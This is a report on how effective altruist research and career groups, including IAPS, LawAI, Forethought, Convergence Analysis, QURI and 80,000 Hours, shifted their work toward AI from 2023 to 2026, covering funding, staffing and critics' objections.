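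In 2025, IAPS appointed Jenny Marron, who had worked at the White House National Security Council and the State Department, as executive director. Wildeford became chief strategy officer, according to IAPS's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron as Executive Director*. Wildeford, one of the two founders of Rethink Priorities, which worked across causes, was by then working mainly on AI.

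IAPS grew quickly. In a review of its year, IAPS (2025) reported hiring ten staff, publishing eight major reports, and selecting 29 fellows from over 5,600 applicants. It also said that the Chip Security Act drew on its research into verifying the location of AI chips, and that a second bill included its proposal for a whistleblower program on chip smuggling. Outsiders cannot easily check how much IAPS influenced these bills, since other groups also worked on export controls.

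Much of the money for this growth came from donors who had set it aside for AI. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,916,898 to IAPS for salaries and operations, and another of $828,049 in April 2024 (Open Philanthropy, 2024). Both grants came under its program on risks from advanced AI, so Rethink Priorities could not have spent the money on comparing causes.

Davis said that both organizations thought they could do more good apart, for several reasons, but he named only their different operational needs.

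The expected size of IAPS makes the operational reason plausible. In January 2026, IAPS expected to have an annual budget of about $10 million and about 50 staff by the end of the year, according to its job ad *Finance Manager* (2026). That budget was a third larger than Rethink Priorities' entire core budget, so Rethink Priorities, as sponsor, would have been liable for a project larger than itself. IAPS also wanted legal entities in the United States and Britain so that it could hire and sponsor visas in each. The finance manager would set up IAPS's accounts with help from Rethink Priorities' finance team.

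The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank outside the effective altruist organizations, took a similar step. It explains in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home* that its board moved its advanced AI work into an independent foundation, Arq, because the board thought such a fast-moving field needed its own institution.

### Whether IAPS has left

IAPS planned to separate from Rethink Priorities in the summer of 2026. The web page for *After Mythos* (O'Brien 2026), a set of proposals on AI and national security that IAPS published in mid-May, still described the institute as a project sponsored by Rethink Priorities.

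Later evidence of the separation is indirect. IAPS's *Special Projects Manager/(Senior) Associate*, a job ad with a September 2026 deadline, did not mention Rethink Priorities, which the January ad had named as the sponsor. It also left out the three weeks of mandatory organization-wide breaks that Rethink Priorities gives its own employees and that IAPS had offered in January. These changes would make sense if IAPS had become the legal employer, but IAPS might also have rewritten its ads in anticipation of leaving. Neither organization seems to have publicly confirmed the separation by late 2026. It probably took place, or was close to completion, but the date remains uncertain.

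The same ad shows that IAPS was still expanding. Its programs team, which runs the fellowship and events, had four people and planned to have about ten by the end of 2026. IAPS had opened a 45-seat office in Washington, and it planned to double the size of the fellowship and run programs connecting AI company staff with officials. Much of the new hiring was therefore for training people and bringing them together. The 2023 team had also wanted to strengthen the field, but most of its projects were research.

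### The second AI team

Before IAPS left Rethink Priorities, Davis and colleagues were planning another AI team. Davis saw a need for AI work outside Washington policy and thought Rethink Priorities might be better placed than others to start new groups and explore new lines of research.

The plan's three main parts were to survey the field of AI safety and governance for gaps, then answer strategic questions quickly for funders and policymakers, and help start new projects where nobody was filling a gap. One such question was which tests of AI systems the field needs. Davis and colleagues gave two examples of new projects: a system for AI companies to share information and an institution to hold them accountable.

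The 2023 team had moved from broad strategic questions toward concrete proposals, and it took that emphasis into IAPS. The new team would return to the strategic questions, so Rethink Priorities was doing more than replacing staff it had lost. This difference helps explain the second team, although Davis did not give that explanation.

Besides the $270,000 plan to employ two researchers for a year, Davis and colleagues set out a $525,000 plan to employ four. The plans come to about $135,000 and $131,000 a person, including some other costs. In early 2026, Rethink Priorities advertised for an AI Strategy Team Lead to set up the team at a salary of $120,000 to $200,000, with applications due by February 8. If the leader earned the top salary, the smaller plan would leave only $70,000 for a second researcher and all other costs. The leader would also have to raise money and, "in time", manage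 analysts, so Rethink Priorities was probably looking for a leader before it could pay for a full team.

The job ad is the last clear evidence of the team. By late 2026, Rethink Priorities does not appear to have announced a leader or published research under the team's name. It may have failed to find a suitable person or enough money, or it may have hired someone whose work is private. Unless more evidence appears, the AI Strategy team is better described as a plan than as a new department.

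The planned work was also within-cause prioritization. If the team did start, it would have increased the share of Rethink Priorities' staff working on AI but not the organization's capacity to compare AI with global health or animal welfare.

### Was this a pivot?

Whether Rethink Priorities pivoted to AI depends partly on who counts as its staff, and a spin-out changes that count overnight.

The 2026 budgets can illustrate the effect. This example assumes that Rethink Priorities spends its core budget of $7.5 million, IAPS spends $10 million, and the other sponsored projects spend $7.7 million, as they did in 2025. It also assumes that half of those other projects' spending goes to AI, because Davis and colleagues do not divide it by project. For simplicity, it leaves out the smaller amounts that the core departments spend on AI.

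| What is included | Total | Spent on AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities' core departments | $7.5M | about $0 | about 0% |
| Core departments and sponsored projects | $15.2M | $3.85M | 25% |
| Core departments, sponsored projects and IAPS | $25.2M | $13.85M | 55% |

When IAPS leaves, Rethink Priorities moves from the last row to the middle one. The share of its spending that goes to AI falls from 55 to 25 percent, although no researcher has changed subject. Its core departments do almost no AI work before or after the split. If IAPS keeps growing, total spending on AI will rise while Rethink Priorities appears to be leaving the field.

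The AI share would fall when IAPS left under any guess about how much of the sponsored projects' money went to AI, but the size of the fall depends on the guess. The share would fall from about 70 to 51 percent if all of that money went to AI, and from about 47 to 13 percent if only a quarter did. The example also assumes that the $7.7 million does not include IAPS. If it does, the second row counts some of IAPS's money as belonging to other projects.

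Rethink Priorities' core departments did not pivot to AI in 2025. Of the $3.8 million they spent outside core operations, $2.6 million, or 69 percent, went to global health and animal welfare. The AI Strategy team accounted for $25,000. The staff who became IAPS had worked on AI from the beginning, so they did not pivot either.

The term fits Wildeford, who went from leading an organization that worked across causes to working mainly on AI. It may also come to fit the special projects program if most of its new projects concern AI, though many of its existing ones already did.

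The other departments also moved toward AI, though less visibly. The global health team put AI first in its list of topics for independent research in 2026. The animal welfare team had begun to study how AI would affect fish farming, and wanted $30,000, about 2 percent of what it spent in 2025, to study AI's effects on alternatives to meat. The survey team had already worked with Open Philanthropy on how workers and the public use language models. Because these researchers still belonged to departments for health, animals or surveys, the change would not appear in the staff list or the budget as a move to AI.

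## Research groups that changed their name or agenda, 2023 to 2025

The researchers who left Rethink Priorities with IAPS kept working on the same subject. Some smaller groups continued to exist, at least formally, but their leaders changed the groups' subject.

### The Legal Priorities Project

The founders of the Legal Priorities Project met through an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School. They wanted to work out which problems legal scholars should study before studying them. When they introduced the project in August 2020, they described its field as a branch of global priorities research, the academic study of how to do the most good with limited resources. They chose to start with AI governance, synthetic biology, extreme climate change and the design of institutions.

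In January 2021 the Legal Priorities Project published a research agenda arguing that cause prioritization in law was important and that few people worked on it. The agenda also listed space governance and animal law as topics for later research.

By 2022 the group had 6.1 full-time equivalent staff, including 3.6 researchers, and spent about $1.1 million a year. Its work still covered many topics. One researcher surveyed biosecurity experts about which legal measures would help most, and others surveyed law professors about legal protection for future generations. Much of this work was based on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority.

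In its May 2023 annual report, the Legal Priorities Project announced that AI risk would become more central to its research. Its staff now expected transformative AI much sooner, a change they said they had not anticipated two and a half years earlier. Officials and legal scholars had taken AI more seriously since the release of ChatGPT, and some of them might write laws that ignored the risk of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. Researchers also agreed more on which measures would help, such as safety tests and controls on computing power.

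The staff also had reasons to leave their old subject, the protection of future generations. Lawyers and officials had become less receptive to openly longtermist work since the FTX collapse, and the group thought it had already made the case for it so well that further research would add little. It would start no major new projects on the subject and do fewer surveys of law professors. It would also concentrate on US law, because if transformative AI came soon, a US company was the most likely to build it.

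Money may have mattered too, although the staff did not list it among their reasons. According to EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI*, the group had received nearly $1.2 million from the FTX Future Fund by July 2022, about a year's spending. By the time of the annual report, some of its other large funders had cut back, and it needed at least $1.1 million to stay the same size. But the turn to AI had begun before FTX failed. The group advertised several senior research posts in early 2022 and hired one of the 79 applicants, Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance.

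The group later renamed itself the Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI. It does not give a date for the change, but it must have happened after the annual report of May 2023 and by March 2025, when the *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* listed LawAI among the users of Convergence Analysis' research. Most of the leadership carried over. Christoph Winter, a co-founder, is still the director. Cullen O'Keefe, a board member in 2022, became director of research, and Mackenzie Arnold, who had been head of strategy, now runs US policy.

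LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* explains the change more briefly. It says that after exploring problems from pandemics to institutional design, the staff became convinced that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time and that too few people did rigorous legal research on it. It mentions neither FTX nor longtermism. The 2023 report is better evidence of the staff's motives, because they wrote it while making the decision and included reasons unflattering to their earlier work.

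| Subject | Agenda in 2020 and 2021 | Plans in 2023 | LawAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance | One of four areas | The main area | The only area, with teams for US law, EU law and longer-term legal ideas |
| Synthetic biology | Focus area | Finish a report on legal strategies | Gone |
| Extreme climate change | Focus area in 2020 | No new project | Gone |
| Institutions and future generations | Focus area | No major new projects on general protections | Gone |
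| Space governance and animal law | For later | No new project | Gone |
| Which problems lawyers should study | Focus area | A method for choosing among laws | Choosing among AI questions |

The method in the last row could have been useful beyond AI. The group proposed the Most Important Case Hypothesis, that most of a law's effect may come from how it works in a few extreme situations. If so, instead of adding up all of a law's everyday costs and benefits, an analyst can ask forecasters how much the law would change the probability of, say, an engineered pandemic, and compare the answer with the same estimate for an AI law. The staff warned that the hypothesis might fail and planned to spend most of their time on measures that they or others had already judged promising.

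LawAI followed the pattern that Hilton had complained about. Its founders compared legal problems, chose AI and specialized in it. No team at LawAI is now responsible for checking whether another problem has become more important than AI.

### Forethought

The Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research and the research group Forethought are different projects with similar names and the same founder. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped start the effective altruism movement, set up the Foundation in 2018. It ran fellowships and promoted academic work. According to EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation*, it was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, worked closely with the Global Priorities Institute, and shut down in 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Forethought Foundation Global Priorities Research*, a notice of a £278,488 grant, describes global priorities research as the study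 of how to use resources to improve the world as much as possible, especially over the long run.

William MacAskill, Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started Forethought in mid-2024 and announced it in March 2025. They said they had built it out of the older Forethought Foundation to help get operations started, and had kept the name after considering about 500 others. A Forethought team member told a reader that the Foundation's fellowships had ended and that the continuity between the two was "mainly legal/administrative". The founders name only MacAskill as having worked on both.

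MacAskill changed his own research subject and used Forethought, an existing organization, to hire different people, rather than persuading a staff of academic researchers to change theirs.

| Forethought Foundation | Forethought |
|---|---|
| Longtermism | How to reach a near-best future, and whether that matters more than avoiding catastrophe |
| Reducing global catastrophic risks | Dangers of advanced AI, especially those other than misalignment (AI systems pursuing the wrong goals) |
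| Affecting the long-run future | Rights for digital beings, ownership of resources in space, ways to avoid dictatorship |
| Fellowships and academic research | A small team that writes for people in think tanks, AI companies and government |

Forethought's founders thought that AI would probably be doing most AI research within two to eight years, that technology might then advance very quickly, and that society was unprepared. They also thought other researchers had neglected dangers besides misalignment. Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations team, where Davidson had written about AI timelines, partly inspired them. Forethought says it hopes to continue the work of groups that no longer exist, including that team and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Global Priorities Institute. The loss of similar institutions encouraged the founders, as did changes in AI.

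It is hard to say how much funders influenced these groups. When Forethought launched, it had enough money to last until about March 2026, all from two wealthy individuals whom it did not name. It wanted another $1 million to $2 million, partly to depend less on those two donors.

Forethought published more than 20 papers in its first year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI might compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and that societies would then face many problems at once, such as new weapons of mass destruction and automated armies. Another paper describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. A third is about whether AI progress would accelerate once AI could do AI research.

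Forethought continued to work on a wide range of topics in 2026. In April, MacAskill posted essays from his *Better Futures* series on the EA Forum, and in May the group published *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*. A Forethought podcast discussed how SpaceX's Starship rocket might give the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity. MATS, a research training program, has a page for applicants titled *Forethought*, where the topics include power concentration, deals with AI systems and space governance.

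### Whether ranking AI problems compares causes

Forethought's researchers disagree about which of these problems deserve the most work. One reader asked whether the group would study gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI systems take over more of the economy and government. A team member replied that two colleagues were quite worried about it, but was less convinced. The team member thought that people would probably see the worst versions coming and act, that some of the likelier versions seemed more strange than bad, and that it would be hard to change the course of events anyway.

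These are the familiar tests of neglectedness, importance and tractability. The reader disputed the first, arguing that people could foresee the problem and still fail to prevent it because each company or country would gain from pressing ahead. The form of the exchange did not show whether the two were ranking projects within one cause or ranking causes.

There are good reasons to treat preventing coups and deciding what we owe digital minds as separate causes. The first needs security experts and constitutional lawyers, while the second needs philosophers and people who study consciousness. Good Ventures treated them separately when it dropped digital minds but kept funding AI safety. 80,000 Hours lists extreme power concentration as a problem of its own, and it told Forethought that Forethought's research was a main influence on a new ranking.

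The objection is that the value of working on every problem on Forethought's list depends on a rapid AI transition being near. Suppose that if one is near, $1 million would do 50 units of good if spent on preventing AI-enabled coups and 30 if spent on digital minds, but would otherwise do no good in either area. Suppose also that the same sum spent on bednets would do 4 units in either case.

| Chance of a rapid transition | Coups | Digital minds | Bednets |
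|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 percent | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

Coups rank above digital minds in both rows because the probability multiplies both figures equally. Bednets move from second place to first. A researcher can therefore rank the AI problems without estimating how likely the transition is or how much good a bednet does, but a donor choosing between AI and global health needs both estimates.

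The example is too simple, since work on digital minds could be useful even if AI advances slowly, and some problems become urgent sooner than others. Comparing coups with digital minds also requires judging how much the experiences of nonhuman beings matter, as weighing shrimp against people does. Forethought still uses some of the skills of cause prioritization. *Better Futures* goes further, because the choice between ensuring there is a future and making it good would have fit the old Foundation's agenda.

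Forethought does not publish comparisons between the problems it studies and malaria or factory farming. Its work is best described as cause prioritization within the AI transition. Donors who have already decided that the transition is near and important will find this work very useful, but those who are still deciding will not. Whether to count its staff among people who compare causes depends on which of these donors the count is for.

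### Convergence Analysis

Convergence Analysis started with a narrower subject than the other two groups. David Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain worked together from 2017 to 2021 on strategy for reducing existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. They published some of their findings and advised people who wanted to act on them. They then spent two years building a larger team.

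In March 2024 Convergence Analysis relaunched as an institute for AI scenarios and governance. Kristoffersson and Cheng (2024) wrote in *Announcing Convergence Analysis* that timelines to advanced AI had shortened and that society urgently needed to know what to do. The new agenda had three parts: research on possible AI futures, detailed studies of particular policies, and public education.

The first part is closest to the group's old work. Researchers choose the factors most likely to shape the future, such as how soon transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to control, and combine them into scenarios. They then look for strategies that do well in all the plausible scenarios. For example, a ban on advanced AI might look best if control is very hard, but wasteful if it is easy. In December 2024 the group used this approach to compare international cooperation, a race for strategic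 advantage and a worldwide moratorium.

Convergence prioritizes carefully, but every option it considers is a way of dealing with AI. Its earlier subject, existential risk as a whole, at least left room to ask whether a pandemic or a nuclear war deserved more attention, and none of its three programs now addresses that question. Because Convergence never worked on global health or animals, the relaunch did little to reduce the movement's ability to compare those causes.

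According to its accounts, Convergence Analysis raised about $800,000 in 2024, including $300,000 from earlier commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, gave $357,000, about 72 percent of the rest, through a program on the concentration of power and a grant for a conference on AI's economic effects. These grants came after the group changed its agenda, so they cannot have caused the change on their own, but they would have made it expensive to return to work on general existential risk.

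The changes did not make the group financially secure. In March 2025 it had nine staff and expected to run out of money in June. It needed $440,000 to reach the end of the year, and it is unclear whether it raised the money. Its largest project at the time was the AGI Social Contract, on how to share the gains from advanced AI. Deric Cheng, who had led the group's governance work, now leads that project as research director of another nonprofit, the Windfall Trust, according to Cheng's short profile, *Deric Cheng*.

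### The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) made tools for people who ranked causes, but did not rank causes itself. Ozzie Gooen founded it in 2019 to improve forecasting and reasoning. Its best-known programs, Guesstimate and Squiggle, let a researcher enter a range for each uncertain number and see how uncertain the final estimate is. Researchers can use the same software to evaluate a bednet program or a biosecurity grant.

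Large language models changed the work of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) in two ways. Ozzie Gooen began using them as tools, which did not commit QURI to any cause, and he also turned toward AI safety as a subject. The EA Forum's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute* page lists the launch of Squiggle AI and several posts on forecasting with language models. According to the Foresight Institute's *Ozzie Gooen*, his main project in 2026 was LongtermWiki, a knowledge base on organizations and debates, and he aimed to improve how the AI safety community chooses its research. He was also testing whether language models could evaluate documents about strategy and prioritization, so he still worked on questions of priority, but mostly within AI safety.

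Later in 2026 Gooen left for an AI safety job at Google DeepMind, and QURI stopped new research and software development. His stated reasons were that the group could not afford enough computing power and that he had become more worried that advanced AI would arrive soon. After long deliberation he judged that he could do more good at DeepMind. QURI has no full-time staff left, but it has enough money to keep Guesstimate and Squiggle running for at least four years, so researchers can still use both to compare causes.

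A reader offered to take over and thought it would need about $1 million for two years. Gooen was unsure anyone could raise that much. He wrote that most effective altruist funders now concentrated on particular areas, such as technical AI safety or biological risk, and that work like his fell between them. The FTX Future Fund had been interested for a while, and Coefficient Giving later had a forecasting fund, but both closed fairly quickly. He thought new donors with money from the AI company Anthropic might change this, but had not yet seen it happen.

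## 80,000 Hours turns to AGI in 2025

Gooen struggled to fund work that fell between causes. 80,000 Hours also advised people across causes, but it was not under similar funding pressure when it turned to AI. In a review of the previous two and a half years, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that it spent about $10.4 million in 2024 and was not raising money in 2025. It also had a large general audience, with 6.6 million website visits in 2024. In that year's EA Survey, 59 percent of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved in effective altruism, more than named anything else.

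### The announcement of March 2025

80,000 Hours had ranked the risks of AI first since 2016, and its advisers already favored people interested in AI, but its podcast covered a wide range of subjects. In March 2025 the organization announced that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. It said it would keep its existing articles and recordings online.

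80,000 Hours based the shift on the view that AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, though staff called this far from guaranteed. They pointed to forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, Epoch AI's analysis of what might limit the growth of AI models, and the views of people inside AI companies. They also cited Zershaaneh Qureshi's report for Convergence Analysis on arguments about AGI timelines. Qureshi was about to join 80,000 Hours.

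80,000 Hours gave three reasons for concentrating on AI. AGI might arrive much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms for it, so people could still influence them. And 80,000 Hours could help more people do so by steering them into the right careers. The argument depends on all three. If AGI were near but nobody could affect how it turned out, a short timeline would be a reason to favor work that brings benefits quickly, such as preventing malaria.

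80,000 Hours set four goals for 2025. Staff would develop deeper views about the biggest risks of advanced AI and how to reduce them, explain why and how people could help, and connect users with jobs that reduce the risks. They would also build a faster internal culture, with more automation and more people producing content.

The collapse of FTX may have delayed 80,000 Hours' turn to AI. After the collapse, 80,000 Hours' chief executive, Howie Lempel, left to run its parent charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation, and did not return. The organization had interim leadership until it appointed Niel Bowerman in January 2024, and the uncertainty made ambitious long-term plans difficult. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined to run its video program, wrote that staff had been discussing the turn to AI for more than a year. On April 1, 2025, soon after the announcement, 80,000 Hours also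 became independent of Effective Ventures, a separation it had planned since 2023.

### What changed in each program

Staff expected the biggest changes where work on other causes took time away from AI. Writing an article about global health, for example, takes hours that could go to one about AI, while adding a global health job to the job board still leaves time to add the AI jobs.

80,000 Hours therefore told readers to assume that it would publish no new articles unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future, and that it might promote existing ones less. The web team added a section on AI to the website and wrote profiles of AI-enabled power grabs, catastrophic misuse of AI and gradual disempowerment. It also simplified the list of pressing problems by removing "meta" problems, which concern how to do good in general. Research into prioritization, which ranked first on an early 80,000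 Hours list, is one such problem.

80,000 Hours also stopped nearly all research into careers outside AI. For example, advisers need to know which jobs help animals most, both to give good advice about careers in animal welfare and to compare those jobs with jobs in AI. Staff could still use what they had learned before 2025, but they would not update it.

About 12 of the 38 podcast episodes released in 2024 dealt with AI, and the team planned to raise the share to about 80 percent over the next two years. At the 2024 pace, episodes on other subjects would fall from 26 a year to about eight. But the team was also considering three episodes a week, which would leave about 31 a year for other subjects. If that expansion succeeded, subjects such as animal welfare and global health could get as many episodes as before despite their much smaller share.

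The job board published about 5,500 vacancies in 2024. Conor Barnes, who runs it, wrote that it already did not advertise all causes equally, and that it would now raise the bar for jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Staff would still list jobs at organizations that outside evaluators such as GiveWell had identified, because this took little effort. They would spend less time looking for new employers in those fields and judging borderline cases, so they expected to miss some less established groups. They also began to display the AI jobs they thought most valuable more prominently.

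Advising changed less, since advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI. In 2024 they received 9,444 applications and held 1,317 calls. In 2025, partly because of a shortage of advisers, they raised the bar for applicants, which cut the number of calls by about 20 percent. They also began approaching people who could soon contribute to AI safety.

Two other programs had little work on other causes to drop. 80,000 Hours had restarted its headhunting team in 2023 to send employers lists of candidates for jobs in AI safety and governance and in related fields such as biosecurity. Staff had spent two to five hours on each list, but with a language model doing most of the searching, a list could take them as little as five minutes. The video program began in 2025 with a channel about AI. Its first long video dramatized *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and had about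 five million views by the time of the review.

### The test for new work

When staff choose what to work on, they now ask "How much does this work help make AI go better?" rather than how closely the work relates to AI. Selling advertising for an AI company, for example, is closely related to AI but may do nothing to make it safer. Better detection of new diseases need not involve AI, but it would limit the harm if AI helped someone design a pathogen.

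Under this test, one staff member wrote, work on nuclear and biological threats was in scope to the extent that it affected the dangers of a world with rapidly advancing AI. 80,000 Hours would still give advice on biosecurity in a world with transformative AI. Staff had recently updated their material on mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, and described such updates as a judgment call. Barnes interpreted the test broadly for the job board, where jobs in biosecurity, nuclear security and even effective altruism movement building qualified. But 80,000 Hours would not study careers in biosecurity or nuclear security beyond their overlap with AI, and it suggested that someone else start a group to do so.

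The test is for setting priorities within a cause, so staff cannot use it to check their earlier ranking of AI above global health. If they apply it to a malaria charity, they will find that the charity does little for AI, but not whether a person could do more good there than at an AI safety institute.

Arden Koehler, who runs the website, defended this approach on the EA Forum. She argued that every organization has to aim at something more specific than doing good. 80,000 Hours used to aim at career changes in any of several causes, and now aimed at careers that help AGI go well. She added that the analysis was not finished. Bowerman had spent several weeks comparing problems such as misaligned AI, coups carried out with AI, and the rights of digital minds. Forethought makes the same kinds of comparison, which leave out global health and farmed animals.

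### Objections and replies

Several readers wanted 80,000 Hours to do its AI work under another name. One asked it to launch a sister organization and keep at least a small multi-cause service under the old brand. Another, who had managed the French translation of the career guide, said he had discovered effective altruism while searching for career advice and would have skipped a site about AI. The largest part of his donations later went to AI. If his case is typical, an AI brand could reduce the number of people who eventually support work on AI.

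In reply, 80,000 Hours staff said they had considered a second website and might still create one. They did not plan to start a new organization, because that would take a lot of work and time and they considered the change urgent. They also thought a cause-impartial organization should tell readers which problem it considers most pressing, and that their website did not yet do this well. But they agreed to keep describing 80,000 Hours as cause-neutral.

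The point about time also counts against the decision. If a new AI career service would need years to find an audience, so would a new service covering all causes, and somebody else would have to build it. One reader argued that the movement needs at least one career adviser for all causes and that 80,000 Hours, with its experience and reputation, was the obvious choice. Another replied that the movement also needs a strong adviser on AI, and that 80,000 Hours might be the only group able to become one quickly. If both are right, the choice depends on which role another group could fill more easily and which gap would do more harm over the next one to three years. 80,000 Hours argued from the importance of AI and did not compare the two gaps.

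Critics doubted that newer groups could fill the gap. The reader who had asked for a sister organization wrote that 80,000 Hours had spent 13 years improving its service, gaining trust and earning a high place in search results. An organizer at the University of Chicago said his student group asked new members to apply for advice from 80,000 Hours and presented it as useful for every cause, though the group already felt uneasy about doing so. He said that after the change, the group would probably send them elsewhere.

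Staff conceded more on this objection. Messinger called the loss of newcomers "definitely a hit", though she thought the change was worth it. Koehler later guessed that 80,000 Hours would contribute at least slightly less to the movement's growth. Bowerman told one critic that the organization existed to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to recruit for effective altruism, and the critic replied that it recruited people whatever its purpose. Staff also pointed out that the career guide would remain available, and suggested that student groups offer members a choice of advisers and explain where 80,000 Hours might be overlooking something. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports local groups, said it would continue to promote the movement's principles rather than any single cause, and saw a chance to fill some of the gaps.

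Another worry was that 80,000 Hours would lose credibility for years if AI progress leveled off. Koehler accepted this, writing that slow progress would probably be "worse for our impact, but better for the world", and that she would still feel good about having stated uncertain views honestly. Staff planned to tell users that a career plan based on fast AI progress might not pay off. Another reader thought the worry was one-sided, because 80,000 Hours would gain credibility if it turned out to be right.

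In a related proposal, a reader suggested that 80,000 Hours publicly commit to returning to its broader work under stated conditions, such as AI investment falling below a set sum each year or AI models failing a chosen benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had already said that it would need strong reasons to change direction again and that it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. It named two kinds of evidence, the course of AI and its own results, but gave no figures. Any single figure could be misleading, since investment might fall while the technology kept improving. Without one, however, outsiders cannot tell when 80,000 Hours ought to reconsider, and supporters of other causes must rely on its assurance that the change can be undone.

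Other readers questioned the case for prioritizing AI. One who worked on AI full time argued that putting existential risk above global health and animal welfare requires longtermism, and perhaps a willingness to let tiny chances of enormous outcomes determine priorities. He did not think a central organization should rely so heavily on a disputed moral view. Koehler replied that the risks were high enough to make such extreme reasoning unnecessary, though the argument might require some concern for future people. The reader still disagreed, but not strongly. Another critic feared that AGI could not be built safely and wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign for stopping its development. Koehler thought research on how a pause could work was in scope, but she was more hopeful about safety and doubted that the whole world would agree to stop.

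Staff most readily accepted criticism of how the announcement was presented. Bowerman apologized to a reader who worked on global health and said he wished he had done more to soften the hurt. Koehler, who had reviewed the announcement, wished it had conveyed more of the thinking behind the decision and more awareness of its downsides. Bowerman also agreed that the Metaculus forecast was a poor measure of when AGI would arrive, since an AI system could meet its criteria by passing a few specific tests. He said the announcement had included it mainly to show how far expectations had moved.

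### Growth and review, 2025 to 2026

80,000 Hours kept growing after the announcement. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, which covers the second half of 2025, and the earlier review together give these figures:

| | 2022 | 2024 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 24 | 37 | 50 in early 2026 |
| Hours people spent with its content | 446,000 | 579,000 | More than double the 2024 total partway through 2025 |
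| Website visits | 4.6 million | 6.6 million | Lower in 2025 |
| Advising calls | 1,423 | 1,317 | About 300 planned for the first quarter of 2026 |

The 2022 and 2024 staff figures are full-time equivalents and include contractors, so they are not strictly comparable with the 2026 figure. Of the 50 staff in early 2026, 15 worked in operations, 12 in career services, 7 on the podcast and 6 on the website.

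Videos account for most of the extra hours in 2025, and someone who watches a video about AI is not necessarily looking for career advice. 80,000 Hours suspected that podcast viewers on YouTube might be less engaged than its listeners elsewhere. The fall in website visits is weak evidence that the focus on AI drove readers away, because 80,000 Hours attributes it mainly to a cut in marketing spending. The marketing team reduced its annual spending from about $3 million to about $1 million in 2025, after finding that advertisements did not attract promising users cheaply enough.

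The podcast had about 127,000 subscribers when 80,000 Hours published *Changes to the 80k podcast*, up from 99,000 in 2024. Its staff hired two new hosts and, by August 2026, had become the "studio team". It is unclear whether the podcast reached its target of 80 percent, because 80,000 Hours does not appear to have published a later count. The 80,000 Hours work listed in *EA Organization Updates August 2025* (2025) fits the plan: the *AI 2027* video, a profile of power-seeking AI, an interview about how AI might take over, and a compilation on how humanity could recover from a catastrophe.

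In May 2026, 80,000 Hours advertised eight positions and described staff capacity as one of its biggest bottlenecks. In August it was recruiting again, including for someone to improve its database of candidates. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), about half the people employers hired after its searches had never been in the database.

80,000 Hours had promised to revisit its priorities after 2025. Early in 2026 it replaced "AGI by 2030" in its announcement with "within the next decade". It explained in a footnote that it still found AGI by 2030 plausible but now thought 2030 to 2035 more likely, with neither period above 50 percent. It also publicly restated its strategy, which had not changed with the forecast. This suggests that the strategy never depended on the exact year.

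In a May 2026 document, 80,000 Hours (2026) described the dangers of advanced AI as the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". It called AI able to do most economically valuable intellectual work "likely by 2040", a deliberately cautious date chosen to keep the document from becoming outdated. It also restated that it was cause-neutral and would change its work if it no longer considered AI the top problem. Neither this document nor the 2025 announcement sets a threshold for doing so.

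Neither the strategy document nor the 2025 review is a full evaluation of the decision. Staff wrote in the review that teams had more energy after the change. They also wrote that they had kept the review short, left out most of their reflections, and made it more positive than it would otherwise have been. A later survey of 91 employers found about 181 new placements through the job board. Employers were as satisfied as in 2024, although they received more weak candidates. 80,000 Hours did not break down the placements by cause in its summary, so the results do not show how the higher bar affected jobs outside AI.

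### The reissued career guide

The career guide was the main exception to the new focus. 80,000 Hours had agreed in 2024 to publish a new edition with Penguin Random House. It went ahead because the text was nearly ready and might attract readers who would later take an interest in AI. Benjamin Todd, the co-founder who wrote the original, spent most of a year revising it. The book came out in late May 2026.

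80,000 Hours called the new edition, *80,000 Hours* (Penguin, 2026), a "cause-agnostic introduction" to finding a satisfying and useful career, and kept the overall structure. Todd wrote in *I'm publishing a book* that it has three new chapters. Two are about AI, including one on why 80,000 Hours considers it the most pressing problem. The book can still help someone choose a career in global health, but it also makes the case for working on AI. In an interview with Qureshi, Todd described futures ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argued that not everyone should plan for the earliest date.

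About 60,000 people read the self-published 2017 edition, and Penguin hoped to reach about 200,000 within two years. If it succeeds, more newcomers may read general advice from 80,000 Hours after its turn to AI than before. Those who then chose a cause other than AI would find less help, because advisers accept few applicants and staff no longer study most careers outside AI.

### Career advice outside AI

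80,000 Hours named two groups that could help such readers. Animal Advocacy Careers advises people who want to work for animals, and Probably Good gives career advice across a wider range of causes. Barnes described a rough split among job boards, in which 80,000 Hours would cover existential risks, Probably Good would lean toward global health, and Animal Advocacy Careers would cover animals. He thought this might remove the need for a new board covering all causes.

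This division works for people who have already chosen a cause, but a student deciding between global health and AI needs someone who knows both fields well enough to compare them. Probably Good is the best candidate, and some commenters already recommended it for broad advice. One commenter who had been reluctant to recommend it found its website much better in 2025. Even supporters of the change, however, said Probably Good would need more support.

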